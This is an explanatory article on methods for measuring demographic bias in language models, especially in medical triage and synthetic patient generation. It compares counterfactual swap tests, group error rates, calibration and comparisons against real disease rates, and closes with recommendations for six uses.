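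Other swaps produce impossible patients. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency cases based on a Boston hospital's records, before and after swapping each patient's sex and name. They excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from the start and made no swapped version of another 22 cases, such as those with prostate or ovarian complaints. These exclusions were sensible, but the remaining 9,346 pairs provide no evidence about how the models handle problems in pregnancy.

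The test also can't show which model is fairer if experts keep disagreeing about the labels and the ranking depends on whose labels the tester uses. The same experts may still agree about individual answers. For example, a physician and a health equity expert might disagree about whether advice should change when the patient is poor, but both might accept a particular answer to a poor patient as safe and useful.

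Finally, the gap may be no larger than run-to-run variation. Young and Matthews also ran every case with the name, sex and age removed, which should make the two halves of a pair identical. Any flips that remain are then run-to-run variation:

| Model | Flips after swapping sex and name | Flips with name, sex and age removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
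| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as evidence that a model was sensitive to gender, and concluded that all five models were. But for the last three models, swapping the sex caused no more flips than running the same text twice. The second column is only a rough guide, because removing details can itself make a model's answers less stable.

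The direction of the flips is still informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman's version less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man's in about 3.8%. When the two versions were identical, the two rates were equal. For chest pain, the woman's version was rated less urgent in 91 flips and the man's in 10. So the tester should drop the flip rate for this model but keep the comparison between women and men.

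In other cases, further demographic swaps aren't worth the effort. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that none of the 1,386 comparisons in its second study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results also ruled out differences in rated pain as large as one point on a ten-point scale. But the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital choosing among these models more urgently needs to know which dose is right.

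### Checking each answer on its own

If prompts have correct answers, the tester can compare the model's accuracy across groups. This requires a reference answer for every prompt but no second version of the prompt, so it also works for questions about pregnancy. But if the groups ask different questions, one group's questions may be harder, and that alone could cause a difference in accuracy.

Many open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so experts can instead rate each answer against written criteria, such as whether it mentions ectopic pregnancy and tells the patient how soon to get help. This requires several reviewers, enough time for them to look things up, and a published measure of how often they agree.

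A reviewer who sees only one answer can't tell whether someone else got a better one. For example, GPT-4o's reply about a dying Hispanic patient mentioned culture and fear of addiction, which is easier to recognise as a stereotype next to the reply about the white patient. Testers should therefore keep some paired comparisons wherever a sensible swap exists.

### Equal rates of missed cases

For yes/no decisions, the tester can compare groups on missed cases (the share of people with a disease whom the model doesn't flag) and false alarms (the share of people without it whom the model flags). Equalized odds requires each rate to be the same for every group. To measure these rates, the tester needs real cases with a reliable diagnosis and a record of each patient's group, but the group doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

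In this invented example, a model decides who may have heart disease. It flags men with moderate or severe symptoms but flags women only if their symptoms are severe. The table covers patients who have the disease:

| Symptoms | Women | Women flagged | Men | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate | 15 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Severe | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

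The model misses 20% of the women and 20% of the men. But swapping the patient's sex changes the answer for everyone with moderate symptoms, which is 65 of the 200 patients, so the counterfactual gap is 0.325.

Women need worse symptoms than men before the model flags them, and the two groups' rates are equal only because the women in the data were sicker. If the women had the same mix of symptoms as the men, the model would miss 70% of them.

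The different thresholds for women and men might still be justified. Suppose the hospital saw 500 men with moderate symptoms, 10% of whom had the disease. If it also saw 150 women with moderate symptoms, their risk was 10% too, and there is no medical reason to flag only the men. If it saw 1,500 such women, their risk was 1%, and flagging only the men might be right. The rate of missed cases is the same in both scenarios.

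That rate also leaves out patients whom nobody diagnosed. If doctors sent home another 20 women with moderate symptoms who had the disease, the model missed 40 of 120 women, or 33%. False alarms need a separate check because the table contains no healthy patients.

Unequal rates don't prove unfairness either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the most accurate possible model will often perform differently across groups, because the groups differ in their health and circumstances. They recommend stating what causes those differences and weighting the data to compare similar patients, as in the 70% calculation above. If the data systematically leave out some patients, even weighted comparisons can mislead unless the tester knows why those patients are missing.

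Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If a model misses 4 of 20 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 8% to 42%. Groups defined by several attributes, such as older Asian women, quickly become this small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes a statistical method that can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, but the estimates depend on the method's assumptions.

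### Calibration by group

Some models estimate a risk instead of answering yes or no. Such a model is calibrated for a group if its estimates match what happens. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. With $R$ for the model's estimate, the requirement is

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every estimate } r$$

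To check this, the tester needs the model's risk estimates, later outcomes and enough patients at each level of risk.

A calibrated model can still miss more cases in one group. In this invented example, doctors scan everyone with an estimated risk above 50%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of 80% | 50 patients, 40 with the disease | 20 patients, 16 with the disease |
| Estimated risk of 20% | 50 patients, 10 with the disease | 80 patients, 16 with the disease |
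| Missed cases | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The estimates are exactly right for both groups, and the doctors use the same threshold for everyone. The model still misses a larger share of cases in group B because more of that group's cases occur among low-risk patients. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that when a disease is more common in one group, a model can satisfy all the usual group metrics only in special cases. The tester therefore has to choose a metric and explain the choice.

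Calibration can also hide a difference in how a model treats individuals. Of the five models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest tendency to rate women as less urgent, but it also tied for the best calibration. Among patients with the same urgency rating, the shares of women and men who were admitted, were transferred or died differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Young and Matthews seem to have included both the female and male versions in each pair in this comparison. If so, every outcome counts once for a woman and once for a man, which would keep the two shares close almost regardless of the model's bias.

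A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of women have a disease and the model gives every woman a 10% risk, its estimates are calibrated but can't help a doctor decide which women to scan.

### Comparing outputs with real disease rates

Some prompts mention no patient, so there is nothing to swap. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked two models to invent patients with 18 medical conditions. They used ten prompts per condition and ran each 100 times per model, which produced 36,000 cases. They compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures for each condition and counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation.

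| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Conditions with a race misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with sex misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study by Zack and colleagues, not from a new run with the same prompts, so the comparison between models is imprecise.

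Real disease rates are a better standard here than equality. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with 140,000 synthetic records from seven older models. In their reference data, about 76% of US patients with multiple sclerosis were women. A model that matched this figure would fail a test that required equal numbers of women and men. One model, Qwen-14B, made 97% of these patients women, so it would also fail a test based on real rates.

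A model may exaggerate a real difference because it writes a typical patient every time. If 60% of patients with a disease are women and the model always picks the more common sex, all its patients will be women. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, it mentioned that diseases were more common in certain groups but cited no figures. A medical school that used such cases would give students a distorted picture of who gets a disease. Docking and colleagues didn't test whether the models would also misdiagnose real patients.

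The reference rates have limits of their own:

- **Undiagnosed cases.** The published figures may understate the share of patients from groups in which doctors often miss the disease.
- **Categories.** The figures that Docking and colleagues used leave out Native American, multiracial, non-binary and transgender patients, and treat "Hispanic" as a race.
- **Place.** The rates describe the United States and may be wrong for other countries.
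- **Small groups.** If 6% of patients with a disease are Asian, a model that never writes an Asian patient is off by only six points. It would pass both the 20-point threshold and the 10-point threshold that Huang and colleagues used.

### Tests drawn from real use

Any of these measures can mislead if the test prompts differ from what people ask in practice. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a short standard test of gender bias predicts bias in longer texts. For each of 40 occupations, the standard test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities that a male or a female word comes next. For the longer tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English.

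Lum and colleagues scored each task on how far the model was from an even split between men and women, how much it favoured men overall, and how closely it followed stereotypes. These scores can be very different. If a model makes 90% of engineers men and 90% of nurses women, its distance from an even split is $|0.9-0.1| = 0.8$ for both jobs, but its overall preference for men is zero.

The researchers then ranked the models on each task. A rank correlation of 1 means two tasks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the standard test and the longer tasks averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The longer tasks also correlated weakly with each other, with averages of 0.04 to 0.18. A developer who used the stories to choose the least biased model could easily choose the wrong one for the English exercises.

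The comparison with the standard test included only seven models, all from two older families, so each correlation is very imprecise. None of the tasks swapped a protected attribute in the prompt, so the evidence about counterfactual fairness tests is indirect. The researchers wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves and recommend that future tests use records of real conversations. Such tests need a representative sample of prompts, permission to use them, and a way to measure effects on people.

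Testers can also combine real prompts with swapping, as Eloundou and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations.

### Choosing measures by task

Bouchard offers a guide for choosing among such measures. It starts from what the model does:

| Task | Measures |
|---|---|
| Writing or summarising | Toxicity in every case. Counterfactual and stereotype measures if any prompt mentions a protected attribute |
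| Yes/no decisions about people | Equal rates of "yes" if fairness requires them. Otherwise, missed cases for decisions that help people and false alarms for decisions that punish them |
| Recommendations | Counterfactual measures if prompts mention a protected attribute and both groups should get the same suggestions |

Which error matters most depends on whether a decision helps or punishes people. A program that offers extra care does most harm when it misses someone who needs it, while a fraud detector does most harm when it flags an innocent person. Some decisions, such as mental health assessments, may help one patient and stigmatise another, so the tester should check for both kinds of error.

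For yes/no decisions, the guide recommends only group metrics. A tester who followed this advice in the heart disease example would find that the model missed 20% of each group, but might never learn that it applied a higher threshold to women. A swap test is worth adding where a sensible swap exists.

Bouchard acknowledges that requiring similar text may be too strict in medicine, where the content should sometimes differ, and suggests comparing only the tone. This avoids penalising correct differences, but a model that leaves ectopic pregnancy off a woman's list of possible causes would pass if its tone stayed the same. Reference answers would catch that mistake. The guide doesn't cover open-ended chatbots, because their developers can't know in advance what users will ask.

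### When prompts mention no protected attribute

According to the guide, counterfactual measures "need not be used" if the prompts satisfy fairness through unawareness, meaning that they mention no protected attribute. The LangFair software applies this rule automatically by searching the prompts for words that refer to a group and skipping the swap test if it finds none (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *LangFair*, 2025). The built-in search covers only gender and race or ethnicity, so prompts that mention a patient's religion or disability could count as mentioning no protected attribute unless the user adds other words.

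Even a complete word list would miss other signals. None of these invented prompts contains an explicit word for race or gender:

| Prompt | What signals the group |
|---|---|
| Lakisha Washington, 58, has had chest pain since this morning. | Name |
| I been having chest pain since this morning. | Grammar common in African American English |
| The patient is 58 and has chest pain. History of high blood pressure in both pregnancies. | Medical history |

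Names are the clearest problem for the rule, since the models in *AgentFairBench* identified the intended race from the name every time. The evidence on dialect is mixed. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) cites research in which models judged speakers of African American English less favourably even though the prompts didn't state their race. But Kantharuban and colleagues found that dialect had little or no effect on recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods. The effect of dialect may therefore depend on the task.

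Medical history is hardest to remove because the doctor needs it. Young and Matthews cite research showing that drug names and the wording of a complaint can reveal a patient's group after the explicit labels are gone. Other descriptions can too, such as "has wrinkles", which *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses to signal age, something a name can't reliably do. A chatbot may also have access to a user's earlier conversations, which *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tests as a signal.

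A word-list test can't run if there are no words to swap. A model that never sees the patient's group will pass a test that changes only the group label, because both inputs are identical. But the model can still miss more cases in one group if it responds to other signals or if the disease causes different symptoms in that group. Similarly, the car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example left race out of its formula but still penalised drivers for it.

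If the prompts contain no words that name a demographic group, the tester should choose another method. When names or dialect suggest the group, the tester can swap the names or rewrite the sentences in another dialect. When a patient's medical history suggests it, changing the history would change the medical facts, so the tester should instead compare missed cases and false alarms between groups, using group records kept outside the prompt. The tester can safely drop the test when the task doesn't involve people, such as summarising manuals for office printers.

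### Recommendations for six uses

The recommendation depends on the attribute as well as the task. A hospital can stop swapping sex in questions about pregnancy but still swap race. General chat prompts need the most sorting, because they include requests such as gift recommendations, for which Demir and colleagues accept both tailored and neutral answers.

| Use | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
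| Job screening | Keep | A name doesn't change an applicant's qualifications. Mixing in applications of different quality makes the test harder to recognise. |
| Toxicity filtering | Adjust | Harmless comments usually deserve equal scores, but some insults work only against one group. Rates of missed insults and false alarms should accompany the swap test. |
| Patient triage | Adjust | Race should rarely affect urgency, but sex and age sometimes should. Doctors need to label the pairs, and the hospital should also compare missed emergencies between groups. |
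| Clinical summaries | Keep | The record already contains the facts, and the summary should report the important ones for every patient. Records that make no sense after a swap should be left out. |
| Obstetric advice | Replace swaps of sex with reference answers | Most swaps of sex produce impossible patients. Swaps of race still make sense and can stay. |
| General chat | Adjust | Some requests call for equal answers, some for different ones, and some allow either. The tester should label prompts from real conversations and score each kind separately. |
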